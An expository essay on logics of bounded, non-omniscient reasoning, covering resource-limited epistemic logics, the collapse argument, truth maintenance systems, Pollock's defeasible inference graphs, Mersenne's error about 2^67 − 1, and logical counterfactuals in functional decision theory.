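The project's laws probably yield far more conclusions per proof than a typical collection of 4,694 mathematical statements would. The 1,496 laws equivalent to x = y each imply all 4,694 laws, which gives 7,022,224 implications, or 86 percent of all the implications that hold. Many of these laws are easy to spot because, as Bolan and colleagues observe, a law is equivalent to x = y whenever one side is a single letter that does not occur on the other side. In x = y ◇ z, for example, the right-hand side stays the same whatever x is, so all values of x must be equal.

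Chaining works only once someone has found the direct implications. One law implies another exactly when a finite series of substitutions using the first law turns one side of the second into the other, so an exhaustive search will eventually confirm any true implication. But if the implication is false, the search may never end, and no general method can decide whether an implication holds, even in this narrow language.

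Refuting an implication requires an operation that obeys the first law but not the second. For example, averaging two numbers obeys the commutative law, x ◇ y = y ◇ x, but not the associative law. Averaging 0 with 0 and then the result with 4 gives 2, while averaging 0 with the average of 0 and 4 gives 1. So the commutative law does not imply the associative law. Small multiplication tables and simple formulas like this one handled a large share of the 13,855,357 implications the project had to refute, but the hardest one took several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean. Forward chaining from the known implications would never have produced the operation that refuted it.

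### Logics in which knowledge takes steps

The simplest way to build limited reasoning into a logic of knowledge is to give the agent fewer rules, as Konolige did in his deduction model. An agent in this model has a set of basic beliefs and a set of inference rules, which may be incomplete, and it believes everything the rules yield. Suppose its only rule is modus tollens, the step from "if p then q" and "not q" to "not p". Bjerring and Skipper point out in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience* that the agent can then derive only "not p" from those two premises, however long it reasons.

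Konolige's agent isn't logically omniscient, but its reasoning still takes no time or effort. If it has modus ponens and a chain of a million conditionals, it believes the last consequent as soon as it believes the first antecedent. Duc, in *Reasoning about Rational, but not Logically Omniscient Agents*, objects to weakening the logic at all. Nobody reasons in one fixed pattern all the time, so a real person may fit one weak logic today and none tomorrow. Even a model with very weak rules can credit someone with conclusions they haven't drawn. Yet the weaker the rules, the less we can conclude about what the person knows, a problem Duc calls logical ignorance.

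Duc proposes that an agent should know a conclusion only after performing the inference. In his notation, ⟨R⟩ in front of a statement means that the statement is true after some use of rule R. His principle for modus ponens (MP) is

K A ∧ K(A → B) → ⟨MP⟩ K B.

Without ⟨MP⟩, this would be the distribution axiom of ordinary epistemic logic. Longer arguments need several actions in order. An agent that knows the single statement "A, and if A then B" can come to know "A and B" by splitting the statement, applying modus ponens and joining the results. If it stops halfway, it may not know the conclusion. Duc treats even the axioms of logic as rules, ones without premises, so an agent has to recall an axiom to know it explicitly.

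This gives the order of the steps but not the effort they take. Bjerring and Skipper measure an agent's resources by a number n, and call a consequence trivial for the agent if the agent can infer it within n applications of its rules. At n = 0 nothing is trivial, and as n grows without limit everything the rules can prove becomes trivial. A logician has a higher n than a first-year philosophy student, so the logician may see at once that "if not q, then not p" rules out "p and not q", while the student needs time to work it out.

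In *Rule-based Reasoners in Epistemic Logic*, Solaki follows individual inferences instead. Each of her rules connects particular statements, so knowing a rule is much like holding an inference. When an agent applies a rule, it moves to a new state in which it keeps everything it knew and also knows the conclusion. An agent that starts with "not not p" and "if p then q" can add "p", then "q", then "p and q". The states list what the agent knows but not which premises it used, so Mira's second route to "91 is not prime" would leave her list unchanged, although it adds an edge to her graph.

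### Alice's two cards

Steps also differ in difficulty. In *Logical Models for Bounded Reasoners*, Solaki (2021) specifies how much of an agent's resources each inference uses, and gives each agent a capacity that shrinks with use. Her example is based on the selection task, a well-known reasoning experiment. Alice has two cards, one showing A and the other showing 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and she knows that any card with a vowel has an even number. She starts with 5 units of time and 4 of memory.

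| Step | What Alice learns | Cost (time, memory) | Capacity left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | (5, 4) |
| Modus ponens | The card showing A has an even number on the back | (1, 2) | (4, 2) |
| Modus tollens | The card showing 7 has no vowel on the back | (3, 2) | (1, 0) |

Solaki chose these numbers only as an illustration. Both inferences have two premises, so each uses 2 units of memory. Solaki assigns more time to modus tollens because experiments have found that people have more trouble with it. Psychologists disagree about how to measure the difficulty of an inference, but Solaki's logic works with any choice of numbers.

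Suppose Alice had started with only 3 units of time. She could then learn about either card but not both, because modus tollens would use all 3 units, and modus ponens would leave only 2, too few for modus tollens. A count of steps would not show this limit, because it treats the two inferences alike.

The model is less convincing about memory. In it, Alice uses up memory as she does time, and ends with no memory left. People can usually clear their minds of one problem and go on to the next, so a limit on how many statements Alice can hold in mind at once would be more realistic.

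### What other limits leave free

A budget does not make reasoning costly unless it covers the reasoning. In *Knowledge on a Budget*, an agent pays for evidence. Write F_a φ for "budget a is enough to obtain evidence for φ". Two principles determine what the agent can infer:

- If φ → ψ is a theorem, then so is F_a φ → F_a ψ.
- F_a φ ∧ F_b ψ → F_ab (φ ∧ ψ), where ab is the two budgets taken together.

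The second principle sets how much of a resource is needed to combine evidence, which depends on the kind of resource. A robot exploring a network of paths might use 3 units of battery to learn p and 4 to learn "if p then q", so it needs 7 units for both. Someone reading the digits of a data stream needs only the longer of the two reading times, because reading the first five digits includes reading the first three.

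Under the first principle, a robot that has evidence for a statement also has evidence for all its consequences, without using more resources. Evidence for "p, and if p then q" is therefore also evidence for q. It is also evidence for every theorem of the logic, however hard the theorem is to prove, because any statement implies every theorem. *Knowledge on a Budget* deliberately avoids assuming that evidence for tautologies requires no resources, because some mathematical proofs are hard. Even so, an agent whose budget covers evidence for any one statement gets evidence for every tautology within the same budget. The logic suits a robot whose battery runs down as it moves, but it does not model the computation needed to factor 3871.

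Limiting the complexity of statements can still give an agent just as much knowledge without any reasoning. *Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic* (Arthaud and Rinard, 2023) restricts how deeply an agent can nest "knows that", as in "Ann knows that Ben knows that it is raining". This limit matters in puzzles where people reason about each other's reasoning. But a tautology that doesn't mention knowledge has depth 0, so even an agent with the lowest depth limit knows it, however long it is. Knowledge also remains closed under modus ponens.

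### The collapse argument

It seems reasonable to require that a competent agent at least know the easy consequences of what it knows. Bjerring and Skipper show that this requirement brings omniscience back:

1. The agent knows the axioms.
2. The agent knows every easy consequence of what it knows.
3. Every theorem has a proof in which each step is easy.
4. Therefore the agent knows every theorem.

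Let the steps of a proof be q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on. The agent knows the axioms, and q₁ follows easily from them, so by premise 2 the agent knows q₁. Then q₂ follows easily from what the agent knows, so the agent knows q₂. Repeating this for each step shows that the agent knows the theorem. A stricter or looser standard of "easy" changes only the number of times premise 2 is applied. A proof of 1,000 steps takes 1,000 applications if one step counts as easy, or 200 if five steps do.

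Adding impossible worlds to the model doesn't help. If every world the agent considers possible contains all the easy consequences of what is true there, it also contains all the hard ones. The argument needs only the three premises, so it also works without any worlds.

Premise 3 is hard to deny, because modus ponens, joining two statements with "and", and removing a double negation are all easy. The premise could fail for an agent with few rules, but the agent would still know everything that its rules can prove. That is harmless if the rules soon stop producing new conclusions, as in the example about divisibility by 6 and 5, but not if they are complete for classical logic.

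A simple test supports Premise 2. If you believe that it is raining, and that the streets are wet if it is raining, you can immediately say yes when asked whether the streets are wet. Such inferences also explain what people do. Someone who notices heavy snow, and believes that heavy snow calls for a winter jacket, puts on the jacket. If people routinely missed such steps, we could not explain their behaviour by their beliefs.

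### Available but not yet known

Bjerring and Skipper reject premise 2 and keep the test. On their account, the question prompts the agent to draw the inference, so the quick "yes" shows what the agent could infer, not what it already believed. If ⟨n⟩ means "after some n steps of reasoning", premise 2 becomes the claim that if the agent knows p, and q follows from p within n steps, then ⟨n⟩ K q.

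The argument no longer shows that the agent knew the theorem at the start. Applying the revised premise twice gives ⟨n⟩⟨n⟩ K q, which describes an agent that knows q after two rounds of reasoning. For a proof of 1,000 steps with n = 5, the agent knows the theorem after 200 rounds. This is correct, because when a teacher leads a student through a long proof, one easy question at a time, the student does know the theorem at the end.

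Jago (2013), in *The Problem of Rational Knowledge*, argues that a distinction of this kind doesn't remove the difficulty, because people ordinarily believe far more than they have explicitly considered. When he plans next week, he believes that aliens won't abduct him before then, although he has never thought about it. He would agree at once if asked, and we would normally say he knew it all along. Similarly, someone who knows that it is sunny and that Billy Bragg is on the stereo doesn't seem to learn anything by joining the two with "and".

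Jago is right about how people use the word "know". An explicit knowledge graph leaves out the statement about aliens until he considers it, but this lets it distinguish having a conclusion from being one step away from it. That distinction hardly matters for a one-step conclusion but matters a great deal over 200 rounds.

Another reply is that the agent holds the premises in separate frames of mind. Jago quotes an example from the philosopher David Lewis, who once thought that Nassau Street ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Lewis used different parts of this inconsistent picture on different occasions. Jago accepts the example but denies that such separation explains most missed consequences. A person working on a long derivation may have all the premises written on one page and still not know what follows. If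 the only obstacle were bringing the premises together, joining them into one long statement would reveal every consequence at once. This objection also applies to *Knowledge on a Budget*, read as a theory of reasoning, since there too an agent uses its budget only to combine statements and the consequences then follow automatically.

### Is the boundary vague?

Jago's own reply compares the collapse argument to the ancient paradox of the heap. Suppose guests at a party take sweets from a box. Taking 3 is not greedy and taking 1,000 is, but nobody can name the number at which greed begins. Similarly, a long proof leads from axioms the agent clearly knows to a theorem it clearly doesn't know. The agent's knowledge must end somewhere along the way, but we can never say where, because picking any step would mean saying that a rational agent had missed something obvious.

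He builds a model and proves that in it, if A follows trivially from statements the agent determinately knows, then it is never determinate that the agent fails to know A. "Determinately" means on every acceptable way of making the vague word "knows" precise. So premise 2 is false, but nobody can point to a particular counterexample, which explains why it seems so plausible.

To measure how trivial an inference is, Jago uses the size of the smallest proof that exposes a contradiction between accepting the premises and denying the conclusion. This proof has 3 nodes for modus ponens and 5 for modus tollens. He means it to measure what the logical words commit a rational person to, not psychological difficulty, though it ranks these two rules in the same order as Solaki's costs. Several trivial inferences chained together can make a nontrivial one. For example, inferring "A" from "A and B" is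 trivial, but inferring the last of 100 statements joined by 99 nested "and"s may not be.

Vagueness explains well why we hesitate to say that someone doesn't know an obvious consequence. It is less convincing for the graph, where we can often locate the gap exactly. For the student who multiplied 7 by 143, we can name the conclusion she missed and the edge she failed to follow. But how much effort counts as negligible is still vague, so where the budget should end is vague too.

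### A total budget

Solaki replies that each easy step uses up some of the agent's capacity. An agent with 100 units of capacity can take 100 steps that use 1 unit each. Step 101 would be no harder than the others, but the agent has no capacity left for it. In the same way, a person who can easily take one more step at any point in a morning's walk still can't walk from Paris to Moscow that morning. Premise 2 holds only while the agent has capacity left.

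Solaki criticises Bjerring and Skipper's limit of n reasoning steps because nothing seems to justify choosing n over n + 1. One could equally ask why a reasoner's capacity should be set at 100 units rather than 101. She answers that experiments on time, memory and attention can inform the capacity numbers, whereas a bare count of steps has no such basis. These experiments currently give only rough guidance, so any exact cut-off will still be partly the modeller's choice.

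A total budget also has to cover a set period. People rest and continue the next day, and mathematicians sometimes work on one proof for years. If an agent's capacity refills every night and it keeps its results, it can eventually complete a proof of any length. A graph should therefore record what the agent knows at a given time, with a budget for how much more it can work out by some later time. This budget complements Bjerring and Skipper's reply, which explains why an agent need not know an easy consequence yet, because it limits how many such consequences the agent can add.

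### Which inference comes next?

None of these logics determines which inference the agent will draw. Duc's operator describes what the agent would know after using a rule, and Solaki's capacities determine which rules the agent has the resources to use. With 3 units of time, Alice can learn about one card, but the model doesn't predict which card.

The gap matters because an agent always has far more possible steps than it can take. With ten statements and enough capacity for one step, it can form any of 100 pairs with "and", but only one of them. We therefore can't predict what it will know without knowing how it chooses.

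Solaki cites the philosopher Christopher Cherniak's proposal to order inferences by difficulty. Such an order helps explain which steps people miss, but taking the easiest step first would be a poor strategy. An agent could go from "A" to "A and A" and then to longer repetitions indefinitely, without learning anything useful. Working backwards from a question avoids much of this waste. If the agent wants to know whether n is divisible by 30, it can look for inferences that conclude "n is divisible by 30" and then try to establish their premises. But there may be several such inferences, so the agent still has to choose between them, and comparing them also uses some of its limited effort.

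The order in which the agent takes steps can decide what it knows, even when every step takes the same amount of computation. To test whether 3871 is prime, the agent may have to try all fifteen primes from 7 to 61. If it starts with the smallest, it finds a factor in one division, but if it starts with the largest, it needs fifteen, and a limit of ten divisions would leave it without an answer. For 3599, which is 59 × 61, starting with the largest is better. Starting with small primes is still sensible when the agent knows nothing about the number, because one number in 7 is divisible by 7 and only one in 61 is divisible by 61.

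## Adding a hypothesis and withdrawing it

An agent that has not yet divided 3871 by 7 can still ask what would follow if 3871 were prime. DragonGod lets an agent adopt any hypothesis it doesn't explicitly know to be false. The agent adds the hypothesis to its graph and draws conclusions from it in the usual way. It marks the hypothesis and everything that depends on it, for instance with a special kind of edge, to keep them separate from its knowledge. If the agent later finds that the hypothesis is false, it cuts the edge that connects the hypothesis to the rest of the graph. This also removes the consequences, except those the agent can infer from something else.

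DragonGod doesn't explain how the agent finds these exceptions. Forward chaining is enough for a single hypothesis. A statement is provisional if the agent can reach it from its starting points together with the hypothesis, but not from the starting points alone.

To withdraw the hypothesis, the agent runs forward chaining again without it. It loses no knowledge, because adding the hypothesis never changed what the agent could reach from the starting points alone. The nodes and edges can stay in the graph, as they do in Johnson and Shapiro's program, and only the provisional marks disappear.

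### Three consequences and two refutations

Let the agent adopt the hypothesis that 3871 is prime and draw three conclusions:

- 3871 has exactly two divisors, 1 and itself. This is the definition of a prime.
- 2^3870 leaves remainder 1 on division by 3871. According to Fermat's little theorem, 2^(p−1) leaves remainder 1 on division by p whenever p is an odd prime. For example, 2^6 is 64, which is 9 × 7 + 1.
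- 11,613 is composite, because it is 3 × 3871.

The last conclusion is DragonGod's own example. DragonGod infers it from the hypothesis, using the rule that a multiple of a prime is not prime. But the hypothesis is unnecessary, since a product of two whole numbers above 1 is composite whether or not either is prime. If the agent also notices this, its graph has two edges leading to "11,613 is composite", only one of which starts from the hypothesis.

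The quickest way to refute the hypothesis is to divide 3871 by 7, which gives exactly 553. Another way is to calculate the remainder that Fermat's theorem predicts. The agent doesn't have to write out 2^3870, a number with more than 1,000 digits. It can start from a small power and keep squaring the remainder, doubling the result where the exponent requires it, and dividing by 3871 each time:

| Power of 2 | How the agent gets it | Remainder |
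|---|---|---|
| 2^15 | 32,768 = 8 × 3871 + 1800 | 1800 |
| 2^30 | Square | 3844 |
| 2^60 | Square | 729 |
| 2^120 | Square | 1114 |
| 2^241 | Square and double | 681 |
| 2^483 | Square and double | 2353 |
| 2^967 | Square and double | 2158 |
| 2^1935 | Square and double | 302 |
| 2^3870 | Square | 2171 |

The remainder is 2171, so 3871 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal any factor. It is much more work than one division by 7, but it remains practical for numbers with hundreds of digits, where trial division is hopeless.

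The two refutations leave the agent with slightly different graphs:

| Statement | Before | After finding 3871 = 7 × 553 | After finding the remainder 2171 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3871 is prime | Provisional | Known to be false | Known to be false |
| 3871 has exactly two divisors | Provisional | Known to be false | Known to be false |
| 2^3870 leaves remainder 1 | Provisional | Only considered | Known to be false |
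| 11,613 is composite | Known | Known | Known |

An agent that has only found the factor 7 has lost its reason to believe that the remainder is 1, but it can't conclude that the remainder differs from 1, because some composite numbers also leave remainder 1. For example, 341 is 11 × 31, but 2^340 leaves remainder 1 on division by 341, because 2^340 = (2^10)^34 and 2^10 = 1024 = 3 × 341 + 1.

The refutation by remainder also shows why the agent should keep the inferences it drew from the hypothesis. The agent inferred that the remainder would be 1 if 3871 were prime, and it rejected the hypothesis because the remainder was not 1. If it deleted that inference along with the hypothesis, it could no longer explain why 3871 is not prime.

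Withdrawing a statement is easy to confuse with denying it. *Dynamic Application of Problem Solving Strategies* (Jacobi, 2013) describes an insurance company that gives an applicant called Danny a risk score of 5.15, including 3 points for skydiving. The only evidence that he skydives comes from Facebook, which the company can't legally use, so an employee withdraws every fact that depends on it. Jacobi gives the new score as 2.15, which is the old score minus 3. But the company's table adds 0.5 points when it is unknown whether a customer skydives, so the score should be 2.65.

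### Justifications with exceptions

A truth maintenance system records the inferences another program makes and works out which statements that program should currently believe. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) summarises Jon Doyle's 1979 system, in which every statement is either "in" (believed) or "out" (not believed). Each justification for a statement has an in-list and an out-list, and is valid if everything on the in-list is in and everything on the out-list is out. A statement is in if it has a valid justification.

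An agent using this system could adopt the hypothesis with a justification that has an empty in-list and "3871 is composite" on its out-list. It then believes that 3871 is prime unless it has a reason to believe that 3871 is composite. The equation 3871 = 7 × 553 provides such a reason, so the justification stops being valid and the hypothesis goes out.

The remainder 2171 leads to the same result in more steps. The agent now believes both that the remainder is 1 and that it is 2171. The system traces this contradiction back to the assumptions behind it, meaning statements that are in partly because something else is out. It then gives up one assumption by adding a justification for a statement on that assumption's out-list. Here the only assumption is the hypothesis, so the system adds a justification for "3871 is composite", and the hypothesis goes out. With several assumptions, the system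 would have to choose which one to give up, and removing one contradiction often creates others.

If a statement has several valid justifications, the system uses one of them as the statement's current support. "11,613 is composite" may at first depend on the hypothesis. When the hypothesis goes out, the system switches to the justification from the multiplication, and the statement stays in.

Loops need more care. "3871 is prime" and "3871 has exactly two divisors" each imply the other, and an agent may well hold both inferences. If the agent withdrew a statement only when it had no justification left, each of these two would keep the other in after the refutation. Doyle's system therefore rules out circular support. *Epistemic Cognition*, a description of the philosopher John Pollock's reasoning program OSCAR, gives an updating procedure that has the same effect. Without its measures of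 strength, it works like this:

1. Collect every statement that the agent can reach by following inferences from the one it is withdrawing, and cancel all their marks.
2. Restore any statement in the collection that has an inference from accepted premises outside it.
3. Follow inferences from the restored statements, and restore whatever they support.

In the example, the collection contains the hypothesis and its three consequences. Only "11,613 is composite" is supported by an inference from outside the collection, so the agent restores it. The hypothesis and the statement about two divisors are supported only by each other, so the agent restores neither.

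In *Inference Graphs* (Schlegel and Shapiro, 2013), the graph itself propagates withdrawals. A statement that loses its support sends an "unassert" message forward to the rules that use it. Each rule records the information it has received and ignores repeats, so that messages don't loop forever.

### Labels that list assumptions

Doyle's system holds only one set of beliefs at a time. An agent that wants to compare "3871 is prime" with "3871 is composite" has to switch back and forth between them. De Kleer's system avoids this by giving each statement a label, which lists the sets of assumptions that are enough to derive it. Let H be the assumption that 3871 is prime:

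| Statement | Label before the refutation | Label after it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3871 = 11,613 | { } | { } |
| 3871 is prime | {H} | None |
| 3871 has exactly two divisors | {H} | None |
| 2^3870 leaves remainder 1 | {H} | None |
| 11,613 is composite | { } | { } |

The empty set { } means the statement needs no assumptions. "None" means the program has no consistent way to derive it.

A statement's label has to meet four conditions. Each set in it is consistent, as far as the program has discovered. The statement follows from each set by the recorded justifications. Every other consistent set from which the statement follows contains one of the listed sets. No listed set contains another. For example, if the agent first infers "11,613 is composite" from the hypothesis, the statement's label is {H}. The multiplication then adds { }, and the program deletes {H} because {H} contains { }.

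When the agent finds a contradiction, the program records the assumptions behind it as a "nogood", meaning that they cannot all be true. Either refutation makes {H} a nogood, and the program removes every set containing H from all the labels. De Kleer's basic system doesn't handle negation, so the agent still has to add "3871 is not prime" to the graph as a separate statement.

To find the label of a new conclusion, the program combines the labels of its premises. In an example from de Kleer, "x + y = 1" has the label {A, B}, {B, C, D}, and "x = 1" has the label {A, C}, {D, E}. Together they imply "y = 0". Taking one set from each label and merging them gives four candidates:

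- {A, B, C}
- {A, B, C, D}, which the program drops because it contains {A, B, C}
- {A, B, D, E}, which the program drops because {A, B, E} is already a nogood
- {B, C, D, E}

The label of "y = 0" is therefore {A, B, C}, {B, C, D, E}.

Labels are especially useful when an agent has several hypotheses. Let G be the further assumption that 3869 is prime. Then "3869 and 3871 are both prime" has the label {G, H}, while "there is a prime between 3868 and 3872" has the label {G}, {H}. Refuting H leaves the first statement without a label. The second still has {G}, so it stays in the graph as a provisional statement. If the agent then discovers that 3869 is 53 × 73, it removes the second statement too.

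Labels handle loops of support correctly. If two statements support only each other, both have empty labels. If the set {H} is added to one label, it propagates to the other, and propagating it back changes nothing. Once {H} is a nogood, both labels are empty again.

With n assumptions there are 2ⁿ possible sets, but de Kleer considers the system practical even with 1,000 assumptions. Labels list only the smallest sets, and contradictions usually appear in small sets, which rule out a great many larger ones.

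A refutation can also be mistaken. Suppose the agent miscalculated the remainder. It would then have to delete an inference that had produced a nogood. That nogood may have removed sets from any label in the graph, so undoing its effects can take an enormous amount of work. De Kleer recommends attaching an extra assumption to any inference that the agent might want to take back. Let M be the assumption that the agent calculated the remainder correctly. The contradiction then makes {H, M} a nogood, but not {H}, so the agent knows that either the hypothesis or the calculation is wrong. It can repeat the calculation or look for a factor before giving up the hypothesis.

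### Reasons that can be defeated

An agent usually has some reason to trust its calculations, though not a conclusive one. Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, calls this a prima facie reason, meaning that it creates a presumption in favour of its conclusion but further information can defeat it. For example, a thing's looking red is a prima facie reason to believe that it is red. Evidence that the thing is not red is what Pollock calls a rebutting defeater. Learning that a red light is shining on it is an undercutting defeater. Red things also look red in red light, so the light is no evidence that the thing isn't red, but its appearance is no longer a good reason to think that it is.

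The two kinds of defeat produce different graphs. Suppose a friend tells the agent that 3871 is prime. If the agent then finds that 3871 = 7 × 553, the equation rebuts the claim, and the agent knows that 3871 is composite. If the agent learns instead that the friend was reading from a table full of misprints, this only undercuts the claim. The agent should stop believing that 3871 is prime, but it can still adopt this as a hypothesis.

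According to the patent *Architecture for an artificial agent that reasons defeasibly*, truth maintenance systems have usually recognised only rebutting defeat. But Doyle's format can also represent undercutting defeat, because "the table is full of misprints" could go on the out-list of the inference from the friend's claim.

Pollock's inference graphs have links for support and links for defeat. Pollock (2001), in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, gives the following rules for the case where all reasons are equally strong. A status assignment marks nodes as "defeated" or "undefeated" so that:

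1. A node with no premises and no defeaters is undefeated.
2. Any other node is undefeated exactly when all its premises are undefeated and all its defeaters are defeated.
3. A node is defeated exactly when at least one of its premises is defeated or at least one of its defeaters is undefeated.

An assignment has to mark as many nodes as it consistently can. The agent should believe a conclusion only if every such assignment marks it as undefeated.

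For example, Jones says it is raining, and Smith, who is equally reliable, says it is not. One assignment accepts "it is raining" and rejects "it is not raining", and another does the opposite. Neither conclusion is undefeated in both assignments, so the agent should believe neither. By the same rules, if two equally reliable people calculate the remainder of 2^3870 and one gets 1 while the other gets 2171, the agent shouldn't treat the hypothesis as refuted yet.

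In these graphs, a conclusion supported by two arguments appears as two nodes, one for each argument, and defeating one node does not affect the other. But the number of nodes grows quickly. If P and Q each have two arguments, a conclusion that follows from P and Q together needs four nodes. OSCAR therefore uses one node per conclusion, with a separate link for each argument.

Merging the nodes creates a new problem. Suppose one table gives 7 as the smallest prime factor of 3871 and an equally trusted table gives 11. Either entry implies that 3871 is composite. Each status assignment accepts one table and rejects the other, so "3871 is composite" has a successful argument in every assignment, though not the same one each time. *Epistemic Cognition* requires a single argument that succeeds in all of them, so under this rule the agent shouldn't believe that 3871 is composite. This seems too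 cautious, because the tables differ only on the factor, which is hardly evidence that 3871 is prime.

Pollock holds that when two arguments for a conclusion both succeed, the conclusion is only as well justified as the stronger argument makes it. Two witnesses often make a claim more credible than one does, but he points out that this depends on the witnesses. If people in a community confirmed each other's statements only when the statements were made up, a second witness would make a claim less credible.

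The treatment of loops depends on the exact wording of the rules. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Pollock's System*, a node is undefeated if nothing defeats it or any of its ancestors. Two statements that support only each other would pass this test. Under the 2001 rules, one assignment marks both as undefeated and another marks both as defeated, so the agent should believe neither. Such loops should rarely arise if each argument has its own node, because inferring "3871 is prime" from one of its own consequences then creates a new node instead of a link back to the old one.

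Pollock also handles a hypothesis by writing it into the nodes. A node then reads "3871 has exactly two divisors, supposing that 3871 is prime". The agent never has to withdraw this node, because the inference it records is still correct after the refutation. This suits a proof by contradiction, which makes a supposition in order to refute it. But every later conclusion has to include the supposition, whereas labels record assumptions separately from the statements.

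### Mersenne's mistake

All these methods assume that the agent has marked the statement as doubtful. In 1644 Marin Mersenne published a list of primes that included 2^67 − 1. Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that this number is composite, without finding a factor, and in 1903 Frank Nelson Cole presented its factors, 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287.

Together with the axioms of arithmetic, Mersenne's false belief that 2^67 − 1 is prime implies every statement by the classical rule of explosion. A logically omniscient Mersenne would therefore have believed that 2 + 2 = 5. The real Mersenne did not, and Gaifman's explanation is that few of the deductive chains Mersenne knew linked the error to his other beliefs, so it did little damage. In graph terms, the false statement had few edges leading out of it. One edge led to the false claim that 2^66 × (2^67 − 1) is a perfect number, meaning that it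 equals the sum of its smaller divisors, because Euclid had proved that this number is perfect if 2^67 − 1 is prime. Little else depended on whether that number was perfect.

The error was also many steps from any contradiction. Fermat had written to Mersenne in 1640 that the prime factors of such numbers follow a pattern. For 2^67 − 1, each prime factor must be 1 more than a multiple of 134. If Mersenne had tried the numbers of this form in order, he would have reached the first factor on attempt 1,445,580.

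This protection fails if an agent discovers a contradiction and keeps reasoning by the classical rules. Suppose it believes that 3871 is prime and then learns that 3871 is not prime. From the first statement it can infer "3871 is prime or 2 + 2 = 5". Combining this with the second statement gives "2 + 2 = 5". Both steps are easy, and the agent could infer any other statement in the same way.

Few people would reason like this, and de Kleer thinks few problem-solving programs would either. In his system, if assumptions A and C conflict, the program gives up only the conclusions that need both and keeps those that follow from either one alone. This works only if the mistaken claim was added to the graph as an assumption. If the agent accepted it as a starting point, its label is { }, and a contradiction can make { } a nogood. Every set of assumptions contains { }, so no consistent set would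 be left. De Kleer's program reports this to the user as an error. An agent that might be wrong about its starting points should therefore label at least the less certain ones as assumptions.

False general rules are more dangerous than isolated false statements because they apply in many places. DragonGod's rule for 11,613 has a small error of this kind. It states that for every natural number x, if 3871 is prime, then 3871 × x is not prime, but this is correct only for x greater than 1. With x = 1, the rule becomes "if 3871 is prime, then 3871 is not prime", which refutes the hypothesis without any division. That conclusion is true, but the same rule for 7 would prove that 7 is not prime.

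An error can also do damage when the agent uses it in a calculation, even if the agent never notices a contradiction. Suppose an agent that believes 3871 is prime needs a number whose double leaves remainder 1 on division by 3871. If 3871 were prime, the remainder of 2^3869 on division by 3871 would be such a number, by Fermat's little theorem. That remainder is 3021, but the right answer is 1936, since 2 × 1936 = 3871 + 1. Doubling 3021 would reveal the mistake, but an agent that trusts its method may not check.

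Each new inference from an undetected error can add another false belief, but it can also lead to the contradiction that exposes the error. Mersenne's error lasted more than two centuries because there were few inferences to draw from it.

### Knowledge in a graph with errors

Nobody can know that 2^67 − 1 is prime, because it isn't. If a graph contains errors, the statements marked "known" are the ones the agent accepts, and only some of them are knowledge. One can find those by removing the false starting points and the invalid inferences, then running forward chaining on what is left. Only an outside observer who knows where the errors are can do this, because the agent would already have corrected any errors it knew about.

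This procedure also excludes some true statements. Suppose an agent mistakenly accepts that 3871 is prime, and believes that 11,613 is composite only because it is a multiple of that supposed prime. The belief is true but rests on a falsehood, so most philosophers would deny that the agent knows it. If the agent also notices that any product of two whole numbers above 1 is composite, it knows that 11,613 is composite even before it discovers its mistake about 3871.

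Errors also restrict which hypotheses an agent can adopt. If Mersenne's graph marks "2^67 − 1 is prime" as known, then "2^67 − 1 is composite" counts as false, so an agent applying DragonGod's criterion to those marks would have to reject a true hypothesis. Mersenne could still have found the error by testing consequences of his belief. If he had labelled the belief as an assumption instead, he could have explored both possibilities side by side.

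## Logical counterfactuals and decisions

An agent can use hypotheses to make decisions as well as to study numbers. Suppose a computer program has to choose between two actions. Its code and input determine which one it will choose, so the statement that it chooses the other is mathematically false, like "3871 is prime". But to compare the actions, the program has to work out what would happen if it chose each of them. For the action it will not choose, this is a logical counterfactual, a question about what would be the case if a false mathematical statement were true.

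### Choosing the output of a function

In causal decision theory, the most widely accepted theory of rational choice, an agent chooses the action that causes the best results. In evidential decision theory, its main rival, the agent chooses the action that would be the best news. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes a third theory, in which the agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best outcome.

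The difference matters when someone else's behaviour depends on the same function. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes two identical programs that must each cooperate or defect without communicating. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

A causal decision theorist treats the twin's action as fixed, because neither program can affect the other. If the twin cooperates with probability p, cooperating yields 2p on average and defecting yields 2p + 1. Both programs reason this way and defect, so each gets 1. A functional decision theorist instead compares the possible outputs of the function that both programs share. Each program gets 2 if the function returns "cooperate" and 1 if it returns "defect", so this theorist cooperates.

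The other party can also be a predictor instead of a copy, as in Newcomb's problem. An open box contains $1,000, and a closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The predictor, who is right 99 percent of the time, has filled the closed box only if she expected the agent to leave the open one behind. If the function returns "take only the closed box", the box is 99 percent likely to be full, and the agent gets $990,000 on average. If it returns "take both", the agent gets $11,000 on average. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty.

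Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between the function and the prediction subjunctive dependence. For example, two working calculators that add 6288 and 1048 will both show 7336, even if neither has ever affected the other.

### The missing graph

Functional decision theory uses a method from causal graphs, in which an equation determines each variable from its causes. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, explains the method with the example of a gene that makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. To find what would happen if someone smoked, one deletes the equation for smoking, sets the variable to "smokes", and recalculates every variable that depends on it. The gene stays the same because smoking does not cause it.

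Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same operation to a graph that also has nodes for mathematical facts. Their rule is

FDT(P, G, x) = the action a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

Here P is the agent's probabilities, G is the graph, x is what the agent has observed, and E(V | …) is the expected value of the outcome. The operator "do" performs the surgery. The FDT inside the brackets names the node for the function's output. The agent can have this node in its graph without knowing the node's value.

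The graph G has to show everything that would change if the output changed. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an operator that could take any statement, such as "the twin prime conjecture is false", and adjust an agent's beliefs as if it were true. They did not know how to define one, so they assumed that the agent already has G. They called working out G's structure "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of their theory.

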